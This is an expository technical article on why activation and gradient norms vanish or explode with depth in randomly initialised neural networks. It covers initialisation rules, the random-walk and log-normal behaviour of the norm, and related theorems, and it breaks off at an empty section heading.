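# How activation norms vanish or explode with depth in randomly initialised neural networks

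## How is the size of a signal in a random network measured?

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Before training, the weights that define each layer are random, and the numbers moving through a deep network can shrink towards zero or grow beyond what a computer can store, at a rate exponential in the number of layers. These problems are called vanishing and exploding activations. Gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight, can vanish or explode in the same way. The outcome depends mainly on the variance of the random weights. A short calculation gives the variance that keeps the average size of the signal constant from layer to layer.

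### Layers, activations and norms

The standard object of study is the fully connected network, with L layers (its depth) of N neurons each (its width). Layer l receives a vector hₗ₋₁ of N numbers from the layer before it and forms N weighted sums,

zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ,

where the matrix Wₗ holds the layer's weights and the vector bₗ its biases. It then applies a fixed function φ to each sum separately, hₗ = φ(zₗ). The entries of zₗ are the layer's pre-activations, the entries of hₗ are its activations, and the network's input x plays the part of h₀.

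The choice of activation function, φ, matters a good deal. A linear network has φ(z) = z, which reduces it to a product of matrices that is easy to analyse but of little practical use. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It became popular after *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) found that deep ReLU networks with plenty of labelled data could reach their best performance without unsupervised pre-training, an extra stage of learning from unlabelled data that deep networks had seemed to need. The leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative numbers by a small slope a, often 0.01. Setting a = 0 gives the ReLU, and a = 1 gives the linear function. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. It is almost linear near zero and almost flat far from it, and a neuron on the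 flat part is called "saturated".

If all the weights in a layer started out equal, its neurons would compute the same thing throughout training, so programs draw each initial weight independently at random, usually from a Gaussian with mean zero. Here the weights have variance σ_w²/N and the biases have variance σ_b², which is very often zero. The weight variance is divided by N because each neuron adds up N terms. LibreTexts' *Weight initialization* shows what happens without this division, using a neuron with 1,000 inputs whose weights and bias all have variance one. If half the inputs equal one and the rest equal zero, the neuron adds up 501 independent random numbers, and the standard deviation of the sum is √501, or about 22.4. With a standard deviation that large, the sum nearly always saturates a squashing function.

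The size of the signal at layer l is the activation norm ‖hₗ‖, the Euclidean length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared norm is easier to handle because it is a sum over neurons.

A second signal travels backward through the network. A loss function measures the error in the network's output, and the gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to all the weights. The backward pass computes these derivatives by the chain rule, from the last layer to the first. At each layer it multiplies the incoming vector of derivatives by the slope of φ at every neuron and then by the transposed weight matrix. The gradient for a single weight is the activation entering that weight times the backward signal at the neuron it feeds, so the weight barely changes during training if either factor is tiny.

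### What one layer does to the average squared norm

Take a vector h entering a layer and treat it as fixed, so that only the layer's own weights and biases are random. Neuron i computes zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ + bᵢ. Squaring this produces terms of the form Wᵢⱼ²hⱼ², the term bᵢ², and a crowd of cross terms such as WᵢⱼWᵢₖhⱼhₖ. The weights and biases are independent and have mean zero, so every cross term averages to zero. Each squared weight averages σ_w²/N. Writing E for the average over random draws, what remains is

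E[zᵢ²] = (σ_w²/N)‖h‖² + σ_b².

Summing over the layer's N neurons gives E‖z‖² = σ_w²‖h‖² + Nσ_b². When the biases are zero, taking the weighted sums multiplies the squared norm by σ_w² on average, and in a linear network nothing else changes the norm.

The distribution of zᵢ is symmetric about zero, so positive and negative values contribute equally to the average of zᵢ². A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which halves the average and leaves a factor of σ_w²/2. A leaky ReLU multiplies the negative values by a, which multiplies their contribution by a² and gives a factor of σ_w²(1 + a²)/2. A tanh layer has no fixed factor, because it behaves like a linear layer when the signal is small and compresses the signal more strongly as it grows.

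Each layer draws its weights independently of the layers before it, so the average factors multiply. For a ReLU network without biases,

E‖h_L‖² = (σ_w²/2)^L ‖x‖².

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived this result by assuming that the activations within a layer are independent and share one distribution. That assumption is false in a real network after the first layer, but the result does not need it. Arpit and Bengio (2019), in *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks*, stated the one-layer result for any fixed input vector, and it holds at every width. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu (2021), in *Fractional moment-preserving initialization schemes for training deep neural networks*, found an exact formula for the average of any power of the norm in a Gaussian ReLU network of finite width. For the square, it gives the same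 factor of σ_w²/2 per layer.

### The rules of LeCun, Glorot and He

An initialisation rule follows as soon as one asks for the factor to equal one.

| Activation | Average factor per layer | σ_w² that preserves the average | Weight variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ_w² | 1 | 1/N |
| ReLU | σ_w²/2 | 2 | 2/N |
| Leaky ReLU, slope a | σ_w²(1 + a²)/2 | 2/(1 + a²) | 2/((1 + a²)N) |

Initialising weights with variance 1/N is called LeCun initialisation, after a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu note that researchers first proposed it for tanh networks some years earlier. It suits tanh because tanh is close to linear for small inputs.

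In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) examined a common heuristic of the time, which drew weights uniformly between −1/√N and 1/√N. This distribution has variance 1/(3N), so σ_w² is 1/3, and in the linear approximation each layer cuts the average squared norm to a third. After five layers, the depth of the deepest networks they trained, 1/243 of it remains. They also considered layers of unequal width, where preserving the forward signal requires a variance of one over the number of inputs to the layer, but preserving the backward signal requires one over the number of outputs. Their compromise, now called Glorot or Xavier initialisation, sets the variance to two divided by the sum of the two numbers, which matches LeCun's rule when the widths are equal. In tanh networks at the start of training, they found that a layer multiplied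 the size of a small change in its input by about 0.5 on average with the old heuristic and about 0.8 with the new one.

Neither rule accounts for the half of the signal that a ReLU discards. Kaiming He and colleagues added the missing factor of two, which gives He initialisation (also called Kaiming initialisation), with weight variance 2/N. They worked with convolutional networks for images, where N is the number of connections into one neuron. They also pointed out that Glorot's compromise for unequal widths is not really needed. If the rule preserves the backward signal exactly, the errors in the forward signal cancel from layer to layer, leaving a single ratio between an early width and a late one. A fixed ratio does no harm, unlike a factor that repeats at every layer.

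He and colleagues also compared their rule with Glorot's in experiments. In a ReLU network, Glorot's rule halves the average squared norm at each layer. Relative to He's rule, this shrinks the length of the signal by a factor of about 2,000 over 22 layers and about 33,000 over 30. A 22-layer network trained under both rules, although its error began to fall sooner under He's. A 30-layer network trained under He's rule, but under Glorot's its gradients vanished and training stalled completely. He's rule helped training start but did not improve the quality of the result. A 14-layer network had error rates of 33.82 and 33.90 per cent under the two rules, and the 30-layer network ended up worse than the 14-layer one.

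### A hundred layers

Because every layer multiplies the average squared norm by the same factor, deep networks are very sensitive to the weight variance. In a network of 100 ReLU layers with no biases, σ_w² = 2 leaves the average squared norm unchanged. At 1.8 each layer multiplies it by 0.9, and the whole network by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. At 2.2 the factor is 1.1 per layer and about 14,000 over the whole network. The signal's length therefore falls to roughly half a per cent of its original size at 1.8 and grows more than a hundredfold at 2.2. Over ten layers, the same two variances would multiply the squared norm by only 0.35 and 2.6. Changes that small are easy to miss, which is part of the reason the problem was overlooked while networks were shallow.

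A network whose signal vanishes gives almost the same output, close to zero, for every input. If the signal explodes, the activations eventually exceed the largest number the hardware can represent. For example, in a ReLU network 1,000 neurons wide with weights of variance one, the average squared norm grows by a factor of 500 per layer, and activations that start at an ordinary size overflow standard 32-bit arithmetic after about thirty layers.

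The same calculation applies to gradients. The slope of a ReLU is one for half the neurons on average and zero for the rest, which again gives a factor of σ_w²/2 per layer. The designers of the VGG image networks had reported trouble training models with more than eight convolutional layers. Researchers at the time commonly gave all weights a standard deviation of 0.01, whatever the layer's width. For one VGG model with ten convolutional layers, the standard deviations that would preserve the gradient's size range from 0.059 in the narrow layers to 0.021 in the wide ones. He and colleagues multiplied the shortfalls together and found that the gradient reaching the second layer would be about 17,000 times too small.

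### Where the problem came from

Researchers knew about the vanishing gradient before any of these rules existed. They first encountered it in recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same layer at every time step and are therefore very deep when unfolded in time. Sepp Hochreiter identified the problem in a 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who supervised the thesis, calls this the "Fundamental Deep Learning Problem" in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013).

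*The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, a later English account by Hochreiter, explains why errors shrink as they travel back through time. An error that travels back q time steps along one path is multiplied by q factors, each a weight times the slope of the activation function. The usual activation function then was the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 0.25, so any weight smaller than 4 in absolute value shrinks the error. The contributions from many paths add up, but the total still decays exponentially in q if every weight is below 4/N in absolute value. Raising the weights doesn't solve the problem, because large weights saturate the neurons and the slopes fall towards zero. Hochreiter reports that this hurt learning on a simple task, in which a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. A standard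 gradient method succeeded in at most 78 per cent of trials with a gap of four steps, and in none with a gap of ten.

Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published their own analysis in 1994, which *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) credits with detailing both the vanishing and the exploding case. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* summarises that analysis and attributes the difficulty to a long product of Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of a later layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's. A recurrent network multiplies by the same weights at every step, while a feedforward network has a new random matrix in each layer, but in both, a long product tends to shrink or grow exponentially unless something keeps its size stable.

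### An average over networks

He initialisation keeps the mean squared norm constant across layers, where the mean is taken over random draws of the weights. If a very large number of random 100-layer ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2 received the same input, the squared norms of their outputs would average to the squared norm of the input. Training uses only one such network, and each of its layers multiplies the squared norm by a random factor that equals one only on average.

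Wide layers keep those factors close to one. Arpit and Bengio calculated that about 6,000 neurons are enough for a single layer to keep the squared norm of a given input within ten per cent with 99 per cent probability. For a hundred layers, the bound requires about 11,000 neurons in each. Because the margins compound, it guarantees only that the final squared norm is between 0.9¹⁰⁰ and 1.1¹⁰⁰ times its starting value, or about 0.00003 to 14,000 times, the same range that the two badly scaled networks spanned. The bound is loose, and networks that wide stay much closer to the average. For narrower networks of the same depth, the average alone does not determine whether a typical signal grows or shrinks.

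## Why does the logarithm of the norm perform a random walk?

Logarithms turn the product of the layers' random factors into a sum, which is easier to analyse. *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks* (Sussillo and Abbott, 2014) applied this idea to deep networks. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of the squared norm changes by an independent random step at each layer, so it performs a random walk. For Gaussian weights, zero biases and a linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activation, the factors are exactly independent at any width, and their distribution has a simple form.

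### The factor from one linear layer

We can write a nonzero vector h entering a linear layer without biases as ‖h‖u, where u is a unit vector. Neuron i then computes ‖h‖ times the sum Σⱼ Wᵢⱼuⱼ. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, and this one has variance (σ_w²/N) Σⱼ uⱼ², which is σ_w²/N because Σⱼ uⱼ² = 1. The N sums are independent of each other because every neuron has its own row of weights. The layer's output is therefore N independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance σ_w²‖h‖²/N, regardless of h's direction.

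The squared norm of the output is the sum of their squares. Statisticians call the sum of the squares of N independent standard Gaussians a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom, and write it χ²_N. In this notation,

‖Wh‖² = ‖h‖² · σ_w² · χ²_N / N.

A chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom has mean N and variance 2N, so χ²_N/N has mean one and variance 2/N. At a width of 100 its standard deviation is about 0.14, so a single layer typically changes the squared norm by about 14 per cent, even when the weight variance preserves its average. At a width of 10,000 the change is about 1.4 per cent.

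The direction of h does not matter because rotating the input to a Gaussian matrix is equivalent to replacing the matrix with another that has the same distribution. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) bases its formulas for leaky ReLU networks on this property.

### ReLU and leaky ReLU layers

A ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. Each of the N Gaussian sums is positive with probability one half, independently of the others, so the number of active neurons, M, has the same distribution as the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin. This is a binomial distribution with mean N/2 and variance N/4. The sign of a Gaussian number carries no information about its size, so the active neurons contribute M ordinary squared Gaussians, and the layer multiplies the squared norm by

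σ_w² · χ²_M / N.

This factor depends on the number of active neurons and the sizes of their outputs, both of which are random. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu describe its distribution as a mixture of chi-squared distributions with binomial weights.

Both kinds of randomness add to the variance. For a given M, χ²_M has variance 2M, which averages to N. Its mean is M, which has binomial variance N/4, so the total variance is 5N/4. Dividing this by the square of the overall mean, N²/4, gives a relative variance of 5/N, compared with 2/N for the linear layer. If exactly half the neurons were active in every layer, the relative variance would be 4/N, because the sum would have half as many terms, and the variation in M adds the remaining 1/N.

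In a leaky ReLU layer, the squared output of a neuron with a standard Gaussian input has mean (1 + a²)/2 and variance (5 − 2a² + 5a⁴)/4. Averaging over N independent neurons gives a relative variance of C/N, where

C = (5 − 2a² + 5a⁴)/(1 + a²)².

The constant is 5 for the ReLU (a = 0) and falls steadily to 2 for the linear function (a = 1). At the common slope of a = 0.01 it is 4.999, so in layers of ordinary width the logarithm of the norm fluctuates almost exactly as much with the leaky ReLU as with the ReLU.

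### Why the factors are independent

The factors are independent of one another, even though the activations in each layer depend heavily on those in the layer before, because the incoming vector does not affect the distribution of the next factor. Its direction has no effect for the reason given above, and its length has no effect because doubling the input to a linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU layer without biases exactly doubles the output. Layer l draws new weights, so knowing all the weights up to layer l − 1 is enough to calculate the vector that enters layer l but does not help predict the next factor.

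The argument fails for a recurrent network, because after the first step the vector entering its single weight matrix already depends on that matrix.

It also fails for activation functions that scale large and small signals by different factors. Tanh, for example, preserves about 98 per cent of the mean square of pre-activations with variance 0.01, but about 39 per cent if the variance is one. A layer that happens to enlarge the signal therefore makes the next layer's factor smaller, so successive steps of the logarithm are correlated. Caesar (2026) explains in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* that part of the argument still holds for any activation function, because once the activations of one layer are fixed, the pre-activations of the next are exactly independent Gaussians with a common variance. But that variance depends on the size of the signal. In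 a tanh network whose signal has a steady size, a small deviation from that size shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each layer, whereas a random walk has no tendency to return to where it began. Kogler and colleagues simulated tanh networks and found that the logarithm of the norm, divided by the square root of the depth, did not have an approximately Gaussian distribution.

Biases have a similar effect. They add the same amount to the average squared norm whatever the size of the signal, so their relative effect is large only when the signal is small.

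### Drift and step variance

With zero biases and an activation from the ReLU family, the logarithm of the squared norm after L layers is

ln ‖h_L‖² = ln ‖x‖² + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L,

where sₗ is the logarithm of the factor at layer l. The steps are independent and share one distribution. Two numbers describe most of the walk's behaviour: the drift, which is the mean of a step, and the step variance, which is the variance that the walk gains at each layer. After L layers the mean has moved by L times the drift, and the variance is L times the step variance. A sum of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian, so the squared norm itself is approximately log-normal.

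Suppose that the weight variance preserves the average squared norm. Each factor then has the form 1 + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance C/N. For small ε,

ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2.

The first term averages to zero and the second to −C/(2N). The drift is negative because a fractional decrease lowers the logarithm by more than an equal fractional increase raises it. For example, a factor of 1.2 adds 0.182 to the logarithm, while a factor of 0.8 subtracts 0.223. To the same accuracy, the step variance is the variance of ε, which is C/N.

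| Activation | C | Drift | Step variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | −1/N | 2/N |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.5 | 3.08 | −1.54/N | 3.08/N |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.1 | 4.88 | −2.44/N | 4.88/N |
| ReLU | 5 | −5/(2N) | 5/N |
| Leaky ReLU, any slope a | C | −C/(2N) | C/N |

Changing the weight variance multiplies every factor by the same constant. This adds ln(σ_w²(1 + a²)/2) to the drift but does not change the step variance, so no choice of σ_w² makes the walk less random.

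To this order, the accumulated mean and variance depend on depth and width only through the ratio L/N, so a network with 50 layers of 100 neurons has the same values of both as one with 500 layers of 1,000 neurons. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) showed that if the widths differ, the sum of their reciprocals replaces L/N. One layer of 10 neurons therefore contributes as much variance as ten layers of 100.

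Many programs draw their weights from a uniform distribution, so the weighted sums are only approximately Gaussian, but this makes little difference in wide layers. Hanin and Nica allowed any weight distribution that is symmetric about zero, has finite moments and gives no single value a positive probability. Their leading-order result depended only on the distribution's variance and, at the first layer, its fourth moment.

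### Exact values for narrow layers

The expansion assumes small fluctuations, and in narrow layers they are not small. The exact average of ln χ²_N is ln 2 + ψ(N/2), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The exact variance is ψ₁(N/2), where ψ₁, the trigamma function, is the derivative of ψ. For a linear network this gives

drift = ln σ_w² + ln(2/N) + ψ(N/2),  step variance = ψ₁(N/2).

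At σ_w² = 1 and N = 100, the drift is −0.01003 and the step variance is 0.0202, close to the approximations of −0.01 and 0.02. At N = 10, they are −0.103 and 0.221, compared with approximations of −0.1 and 0.2. Setting the drift to zero preserves the typical squared norm. Caesar writes the required weight variance as σ_w² = (N/2)e^(−ψ(N/2)), or about 1 + 1/N.

A ReLU network needs an average over the number of active neurons, and it has one complication. With probability 2^(−N) all the sums in a layer are negative, the output is exactly zero, and the logarithm is minus infinity. At a width of 100 this practically never happens. At a width of 10 it happens once in 1,024 layers, which is enough for about 9 per cent of 100-layer networks to output zero for a given input. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu therefore calculated the walk on the condition that the output is not zero. Each number of active neurons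 from 1 to N then has its binomial probability, slightly enlarged to make up for the missing zero. Converted to the squared norm, their result is

drift = ln σ_w² + ln(2/N) + E[ψ(M/2)],  step variance = E[ψ₁(M/2)] + Var[ψ(M/2)],

where the averages and the variance are over M. The first term of the step variance comes from the sizes of the active neurons' outputs and the second from their number. At He initialisation and N = 100, the drift is −0.0254, against −0.025 from the expansion.

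For the leaky ReLU, Kogler and colleagues found a formula with a single integral. They started from the identity

ln x = ∫₀^∞ (e^(−t) − e^(−xt)) dt/t,

which replaces the average of a logarithm with an average of exponentials. The exponential of a sum over neurons is a product over neurons, and since the neurons are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. In the notation used here,

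drift = ln(σ_w²/N) + ∫₀^∞ (e^(−t) − m(t)^N) dt/t,

where m(t) = ½(1 + 2t)^(−1/2) + ½(1 + 2a²t)^(−1/2).

Kogler and colleagues tabulated the Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run growth rate per layer of the logarithm of the unsquared norm and equals half the drift. For a slope of 0.01 and the variance that preserves the average, doubling their values gives a drift of −0.082 at a width of 32, close to the −0.078 from the expansion. At a width of 8, the doubled value is −0.43 and the expansion gives −0.31. At a width of 2, they are −2.87 and −1.25. This last gap is large because the expansion assumes small fluctuations, but in a layer of two neurons both sums are negative a quarter of the time, and the layer then multiplies the squared norm by an extra factor of 0.0001.

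### Sussillo and Abbott's derivation

Mathematicians studied the linear case, a product of random matrices applied to a vector, long before anyone applied it to deep learning. Harry Furstenberg and Harry Kesten proved general results about the growth rate of such products around 1960. *The Stability of Large Random Matrices and Their Products* (Cohen and Newman, 1984) covers products of Gaussian matrices, with the stability of ecosystems as one application. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu later adapted its techniques to ReLU networks.

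Sussillo and Abbott came to the problem from the vanishing gradient, so their walk runs backward, from the last layer to the first. They gave the weights variance g²/N, which makes their scale g the same as σ_w. If z is the factor by which one layer with g = 1 multiplies the squared norm of the backward signal, then over L layers the logarithm of the squared norm changes by

L ln g² + ln z₁ + ln z₂ + … + ln z_L.

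They chose g = exp(−½E[ln z]) to make the average of this sum zero. They worked with the logarithm because they wanted most networks to train and would accept an occasional failure. The average of the product itself depends heavily on rare networks with very large gradients.

Their calculation used random vectors in place of the gradients of a real task. For a linear network, z is χ²_N/N, the average of ln z is about −1/N, and the corrected scale is

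g = exp(1/(2N)).

For a ReLU network they assumed that the slopes set about half the rows of the transposed weight matrix to zero and leave independent Gaussians in the others. This assumption is less obvious than for the forward signal, because the weights in the matrices also determine which neurons are active. Hanin and Nica later proved it valid for a fixed vector multiplied by the Jacobian of a ReLU network. In outline, they multiplied all the weights and the bias feeding each neuron by a random sign. This does not change the distribution of the network, since the weights are as likely to be positive as negative, but it makes each neuron active with probability one half. A second set of random signs, on the weights leaving each neuron, makes the signs that remain in the matrices independent of which neurons are active. The pattern of active neurons is then independent of the weight matrices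 and independent from one layer to the next.

Sussillo and Abbott found that their expansion for the ReLU was inaccurate at some widths, so they computed the averages numerically and fitted simple formulas to them. For widths of six or more, these are

E[ln z] ≈ −ln 2 − 2.4/(N − 2.4),  Var[ln z] ≈ 5/(N − 4),

and the corrected scale is

g = √2 · exp(1.2/(N − 2.4)).

They left out the cases in which a layer had no active neurons, which they expected to matter below a width of about 20.

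Two of Sussillo and Abbott's printed formulas contain slips. The first gives the step variance for the logarithm of the squared norm in a linear network as 1/(2N), but the correct value is 2/N. The logarithm of the unsquared norm is half as large, so its step variance is a quarter of that, or 1/(2N), and this is the logarithm they show in their plot of the walk. Their fitted variance for the ReLU does refer to the squared norm. Comparing the two printed formulas directly would therefore suggest that a wide ReLU layer adds ten times as much variance as a linear one, when the true ratio is 2.5.

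The second slip is in the expansion for the ReLU, where they give the average of ln z as −ln 2 − 2/N. The last term should be −5/(2N). The variance of z is 5/(4N), of which 1/N comes from the sizes of the active neurons' outputs and 1/(4N) from their number. Leaving out the second part gives exactly −2/N, which is too small by a fifth however large N is. The fitted coefficient of 2.4 is close to the correct 2.5, so it removes most of the error. In a 500-layer ReLU network of width 100, a scale based on −2/N would leave a total drift of about −2.7, while the fitted scale leaves about −0.4.

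Their simulations support the corrected scales. In one, they sent random vectors backward through linear networks with 500 layers of 100 neurons, using g = 1.005. The average logarithm stayed close to zero at every depth, and the variance grew linearly, as the theory predicts. In another, they searched for the best g in 200-layer networks between 20 and 200 neurons wide, averaging 200 random networks at each width. The results agreed well with their formulas for linear and ReLU networks. They had no formula for tanh, but expected its best g to lie between the other two, because the slopes of tanh weaken the backward signal without cutting it off entirely. They recommended values between 1.1 and 1.3 for tanh. The exact choice matters less there because saturation offsets part of the growth that large weights cause. Linear networks do not saturate, so over 200 layers a one per cent change in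 g changes the signal's typical length by a factor of about seven.

### Five hundred layers of one hundred neurons

In the linear networks of the first simulation, σ_w² = 1 preserves the average squared norm, but the logarithm of the squared norm has a drift of −1/100 and a variance of 2/100 per layer. Over 500 layers, the mean of the logarithm falls by 5 and its variance reaches 10. The typical squared norm is then e^(−5), or 0.0067, times its starting value, and the typical norm is about 0.08 times its starting value.

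The correction raises g from 1 to 1.005 and σ_w² from 1 to about 1.01. This cancels the drift, but the variance is still 10. The table gives the same calculation for ReLU networks, using the leading-order drift and step variance. Its last column is the range within one standard deviation of the mean logarithm, which covers about two thirds of networks if the walk is Gaussian.

| Network (N = 100, L = 500) | σ_w² | Mean change in log squared norm | Variance | Typical length, relative to the input | Range for about two thirds of networks |
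|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, uncorrected | 1 | −5 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.017 to 0.40 |
| Linear, corrected | 1.01 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.21 to 4.9 |
| ReLU, He initialisation | 2 | −12.5 | 25 | 0.002 | 0.00016 to 0.023 |
| ReLU, corrected | 2.05 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 0.08 to 12 |

Correcting the weight variance of a linear network by one per cent thus changes the typical length by a factor of twelve. The correction leaves the relative spread unchanged. In the corrected ReLU networks, the ends of the range still differ by a factor of about 150.

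Wider layers reduce both the drift and the spread. With 1,000 neurons per layer instead of 100, the logarithm of the squared norm in an uncorrected linear network of 500 layers changes by −0.5 on average, with a variance of 1. The output vector is typically 0.78 times as long as the input, and the ratio is between 0.47 and 1.28 in about two thirds of such networks.

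## How accurate is the log-normal approximation?

The network's width and depth determine how close the log-norm walk is to a Gaussian. If both are large, a single number determines the walk's mean and variance. If the width is fixed and only the depth grows, the walk can become close to Gaussian even with two neurons per layer, but its mean and variance must then be calculated from exact formulas.

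### Hanin and Nica's theorem

Take a ReLU network with He initialisation, an input of N₀ entries and layers of widths N₁ to N_L. Let J be the Jacobian of its output with respect to its input, and let u be a fixed vector of length one. Hanin and Nica proved that the logarithm of (N₀/N_L)‖Ju‖² is approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

β = 5(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_L) + 2(μ₄ − 3)(Σⱼ uⱼ⁴)/N₁.

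The factor N₀/N_L accounts for any difference between the input and output widths. Without biases, the output of a ReLU network is exactly J times its input, so the theorem also applies to the activation norm. The mean of a log-normal variable is exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its logarithm. Here that is e⁰ = 1, as it should be under He initialisation. For a linear network, the 5 becomes a 2 and the last term is halved.

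The last term comes from the first layer alone. Here μ₄ is the average fourth power of a weight after rescaling to variance one, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one. The sum Σⱼ uⱼ⁴ is one if the input has a single nonzero entry and 1/N₀ if all its entries have the same size. With uniform weights, this term lowers β by at most 2.4/N₁, about half of what one layer contributes. Apart from this term, the order of the layers makes no difference, so a narrow layer adds the same variance near the input as near the output. Random biases don't affect the result for the Jacobian, as long as their distribution meets the same conditions as the weight distribution.

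Hanin and Nica measured the error by the largest gap between the true cumulative distribution and the Gaussian one. As long as β stays within a fixed range that excludes zero, the gap is at most a constant times

(1/N₁² + 1/N₂² + … + 1/N_L²)^(1/5).

For equal widths and a fixed ratio L/N, this bound shrinks only as N^(−1/5), so halving it takes a network 32 times as wide and 32 times as deep. They did not calculate the constant. Their corollary for ReLU networks omits the power of 1/5, but they derived it from the theorem, which includes that power, so they proved only the weaker bound.

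The actual error is much smaller than this suggests. For Gaussian weights, the exact drift and step variance give the true mean and variance of the walk. The table lists these means and variances for ReLU networks with as many layers as neurons per layer (β = 5), excluding networks whose output is zero.

| Width and depth | Mean of log squared norm | Variance | Chance of zero output |
|---|---|---|---|
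| Theorem | −2.5 | 5 | – |
| 1,000 | −2.50 | 5.02 | negligible |
| 100 | −2.54 | 5.2 | negligible |
| 10 | −3.07 | 8.7 | 1% |

At a width of 100, the cumulative probabilities given by the theorem's Gaussian are off by at most about one percentage point. At a width of 10, they are off by up to roughly ten points, mainly because the theorem's variance is too small.

### How the proofs work

Hanin and Nica gave one proof for the moments of the squared norm and another for its distribution. For the moments, they write each entry of J as a sum over paths through the network. A path consists of one neuron from every layer and contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active. The k-th power of the squared norm is then a sum over sets of 2k paths. Because the weights are distributed symmetrically about zero, a set affects the average only if its paths together use every connection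 an even number of times.

What remains is equivalent to an average over k paths that pick their neurons at random. In a layer of N neurons, the k paths usually pick k different neurons, and the layer contributes a factor of one. With probability of about k(k − 1)/(2N), exactly two of them meet at a neuron, and the factor is 6. Of this, a factor of 3 comes from the three ways of pairing four path segments, and a factor of 2 arises because the two paths now need only one active neuron between them. The average factor for the layer is therefore about

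1 + 5k(k − 1)/(2N).

Multiplying over the layers gives approximately exp(βk(k − 1)/2), which is the k-th moment of a log-normal variable whose logarithm has mean −β/2 and variance β. The error comes from larger coincidences, such as three paths meeting, which have a probability of order 1/N². The fourth moment of the weights enters when two paths share a connection. In the first layer this happens whenever two paths leave the same input entry and meet, but in later layers the paths must meet twice in succession, which also has a probability of order 1/N².

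The moments alone don't determine the distribution, because other distributions have the same moments as a log-normal one. The second proof therefore works with the walk directly. If the weights are not Gaussian, the steps of the walk are not quite independent, because the variance of each step depends on how evenly the incoming signal is spread over the neurons. Hanin and Nica subtracted from each step its expected value given all the earlier layers. The remainders add up to a martingale, a process whose next change has mean zero given its past. A version of the central limit theorem applies to martingales if no single step contributes much and the conditional variances add up to a nearly fixed total. After the first layer the signal is spread over many neurons, so each conditional variance is 5/N plus a term of order 1/N². The total is close to β, and the subtracted expected values add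 up to about −β/2. The power of 1/5 comes from the general martingale theorem.

### The order of the limits

The log-normal result appears only if width and depth grow together. In a linear network of depth L and width N, with Gaussian weights that preserve the average squared norm, the logarithm of the output's squared norm relative to the input's has a mean of about −L/N and a variance of about 2L/N. If the depth stays at 50 while the width goes to infinity, both tend to zero and the norm stops fluctuating. If the width stays at 100 while the depth goes to infinity, the logarithm falls without limit, and only its average change per layer converges. Hanin and Nica print this limit as plus infinity, but the drift is negative. If both grow with L/N fixed at one half, the logarithm approaches a Gaussian with mean −0.5 and variance 1.

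Mean-field theory takes the width to infinity first, which replaces averages over a layer's neurons with their expectations. Its accuracy for a real network depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/N. In a ReLU network with 1,000 neurons per layer, the logarithm of the squared norm has a standard deviation of about 0.22 at 10 layers and 0.71 at 100 layers.

The fluctuations also affect individual outputs. For a fixed last hidden layer, an output neuron with Gaussian weights is exactly Gaussian, with a variance proportional to that layer's squared norm. Over all random networks, its output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. The average fourth power of a Gaussian with mean zero is 3 times its squared variance, but for this mixture the factor is about 3e^β. When L/N = 0.1 the factor is 4.9, so extreme outputs are much more common than for a Gaussian with the same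 variance.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, asked how fast the depth can grow before the output stops approaching its infinite-width Gaussian limit. Her general theorem covers non-Gaussian weights and any activation function with bounded slope, but it allows the depth to grow only in proportion to the cube root of log₂ N, which is 2.7 for a million neurons per layer. For a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and a single input, she obtained a bound of order L/N, so the general condition is far stricter than this case requires. The L/N bound agrees with the log-normal theory, in which β also vanishes when L/N does.

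### Geometric Brownian motion

The theorem describes the norm at one depth, but the whole path from input to output also has a limit. Li, Nica and Roy (2023), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, measured depth by t = l/N, so that a network of depth L ends at t = L/N. In a ReLU network with He initialisation, each layer multiplies the squared norm by 1 + R/√N, where R has mean zero and variance 5. As the width grows, the steps become smaller and more numerous, and the squared norm, X, approaches a solution of

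dX = √5 · X dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. The solution is known as geometric Brownian motion:

X(t) = X(0) · exp(√5 · B(t) − 5t/2).

B(t) has mean zero and variance t, so the logarithm has mean −5t/2 and variance 5t, in agreement with Hanin and Nica. The equation for X has no drift because the average squared norm stays constant, and the drift of −5/2 appears only in the logarithm.

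We can use the continuous version to calculate probabilities across all depths at once. For example, in this version the squared norm has exactly a one in ten chance of reaching ten times its starting value at some depth. In a network of finite width, the chance is at most one in ten.

### Several inputs at once

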